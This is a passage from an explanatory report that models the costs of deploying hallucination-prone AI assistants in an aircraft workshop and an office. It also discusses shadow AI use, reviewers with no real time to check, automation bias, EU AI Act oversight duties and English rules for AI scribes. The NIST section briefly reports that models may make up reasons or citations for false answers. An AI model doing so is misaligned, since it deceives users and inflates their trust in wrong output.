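| Cost of the wrong torques, in minutes | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 15,000 | 30,520 | 6,045 |

Free-form answers save the technicians about 75 hours of looking things up, but they double the total cost. An assistant that quotes the table beats the manual on both lookup time and total cost, so the workshop should deploy that version. Quoting the table also makes answers easier to check, which is one of the two ways out of Cook's top right corner.

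Free answers would be better than the manual if a missed error set work back by less than 1,120 minutes, or about 19 hours. They would be better than the option in the quoted row only if the delay were less than about 105 minutes, which seems unlikely for an aircraft.

The case for quotation depends on the 90% catch rate. If technicians caught fewer than about 72% of the wrong rows, the manual would be the better choice. The pilot therefore needs enough planted errors to show that the true rate is above that threshold. If technicians caught 18 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence, and the workshop could not rule out that the manual is better. If they caught 90 of 100, the lower limit would be 82%, which is high enough to favour quotation.

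Even so, the workshop might want technicians to open the manual for every flight-control bolt. The average of 5,000 minutes combines many hours of rework with a very small chance of a crash, and an employer can reasonably refuse to treat the risk of a crash as equivalent to some number of hours of rework.

### The internal announcement

An office manager has to tell 40 colleagues that a training session has moved to another room. Writing the message without the assistant takes 15 minutes, and about 5 in 1,000 of these messages contain a wrong detail. Using a draft from the assistant takes 5 minutes, including the time to read it. Of every 1,000 drafts, 10 contain a wrong detail, and the manager misses 6 of these errors. An error that gets sent wastes 120 minutes in total, because some colleagues go to the wrong room and somebody has to send a correction.

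Writing 1,000 messages by hand takes 15,000 minutes and causes 600 minutes of confusion, while using the assistant takes 5,000 minutes and causes 720 minutes of confusion. The manager should use the assistant freely, even though it has the same error rate as the torque assistant and its user catches the same share of errors. Writing by hand would be the better choice only if a missed error wasted more than 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

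The manager does not need to run a pilot either, because measuring the catch rate could not change the decision. Even if nobody caught any errors, the assistant's total would rise only from 5,720 minutes to 6,200. Counting the corrections that colleagues ask for is enough monitoring.

Whether to use the assistant for an announcement depends on what the announcement contains. A message to staff that a crane is safe to use again should be treated like the torque question, even if the same manager writes it in the same program as routine announcements. An employer who approves the assistant for all emails would allow its use for both kinds of message.

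### What it costs to refuse

Caution has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody investigates the accidents that a better tool would have prevented. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues followed many of the assistant's errors but were still more accurate with it than without it, so a clinic that banned it would have lost that gain. NIST also warns that experts may be needlessly averse to generative AI and so deprive themselves or others of its benefits.

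Suppose the workshop in the torque example handles 100 torque questions a day and spends six months, or 125 working days, debating whether to introduce the quoted table. In that time, it answers 12,500 questions from the manual. This leads to roughly 12 or 13 more wrong torques and more than 800 more hours of looking things up than if it had used the quoted table.

Staff may also ignore a ban. NHS England warns hospitals that some users may turn to products their employer does not supervise. Employers may not know what their staff already use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes asking a room of people to name every AI system in use. They list three or four obvious ones, and then the human resources team mentions a screening tool it is trying out.

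Suppose that after a ban, technicians take 300 of every 1,000 torque questions to a chatbot on their own phones. The chatbot has no access to the manual, so it is wrong 2% of the time, and the technicians catch 40% of its errors. Those 300 questions produce 3.6 wrong torques, and the 700 they look up in the manual produce 1.4. The total of 5 is nearly as bad as the 6 from approved free answers, and the workshop has no log of what the chatbot answered.

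This is a reason to offer staff a safe, quick tool rather than approve whatever they already use. If the approved tool takes ten minutes to open, staff will go back to using their phones. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. An employer's choice is easier because it can start with one type of question in one workshop and withdraw the tool the next day.

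### Reviewers in name only

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that people do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how it reached them. He complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI. Many organisations respond to every worry about hallucination by promising that a person will review the output.

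A reviewer who catches 40% of errors is better than none, but an organisation that relies on review may drop a safeguard that works better. Suppose the workshop already has an inspector who measures finished bolts and finds 90% of those tightened to the wrong torque. If the assistant gives 10 wrong answers per 1,000, the technician's review leaves 6, and the inspector reduces the number of wrongly tightened bolts to 0.6. If the manager then drops the inspection because "a technician reviews every answer", the number rises to 6.

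A heavy workload can lead reviewers to approve notes without checking them. Someone who has to approve 200 notes in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read one, let alone compare it with a recording. An employer should therefore count a reviewer as a safeguard only if that person has enough knowledge, time and authority to be fairly held responsible. When comparing forms of use, the employer should use the reviewer's catch rate from the pilot. Without a pilot, a prudent employer would assume a low catch rate.

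### What the rules ask of employers

The voluntary NIST guidance calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it as false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that departs from the material it was given or contradicts its earlier statements. The guidance warns that a model may also make up reasons or citations for a false answer, which can lead users to trust the answer more. It treats over-reliance on AI and needless aversion to it as parts of the same risk, which concerns how people and AI systems work together.

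The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, the provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

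Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for a workshop, because a badly tightened bolt can take years to fail.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

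The rules for high-risk systems may never apply to many workplace assistants. IAPP explains that classification in the listed areas depends on a system's purpose and actual use, so a chatbot that answers general staff questions is treated differently from one that ranks job applicants. An assistant that gives torque values could fall outside the high-risk category even though a wrong value can kill, and its owner would then have to set up oversight without these rules.

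Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also discuss how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Awareness may not achieve much anyway, judging by the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

### AI note-taking in English hospitals

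England has newer and more specific rules for AI scribes. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. It is a device if it orders tests without a clinician's approval or suggests diagnoses. A scribe that only writes summaries also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis".

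On the same day, 29 July, the regulator and the health service sent hospitals a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The letter says users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Hospital boards should consider the risk of automation bias, train staff in the tool's limits, explain how to report incidents and keep monitoring the results. Their contracts should let them audit the product and deal with changes such as updates to the AI model. Earlier guidance from NHS England also tells each hospital to assign a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards.

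The NHS has strong reasons to want AI scribes, which it expects to cut paperwork, free time for more appointments and shorten waiting lists. But *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, has already found these errors in practice. Twenty-seven products were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

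These rules depend heavily on the reviewing clinician, whose presence helps keep a scribe outside device regulation. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a scribe does more than take dictation, because it selects what is important enough to include in a summary. The college expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* add that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

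The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to try safer design and other protective measures first. A reminder to "check this note" is a warning. A hospital could test whether doctors' checks work by planting errors in the notes of mock consultations, where a missed error would not harm a patient. The joint letter asks boards to monitor risks, but not to measure how many errors their doctors catch.
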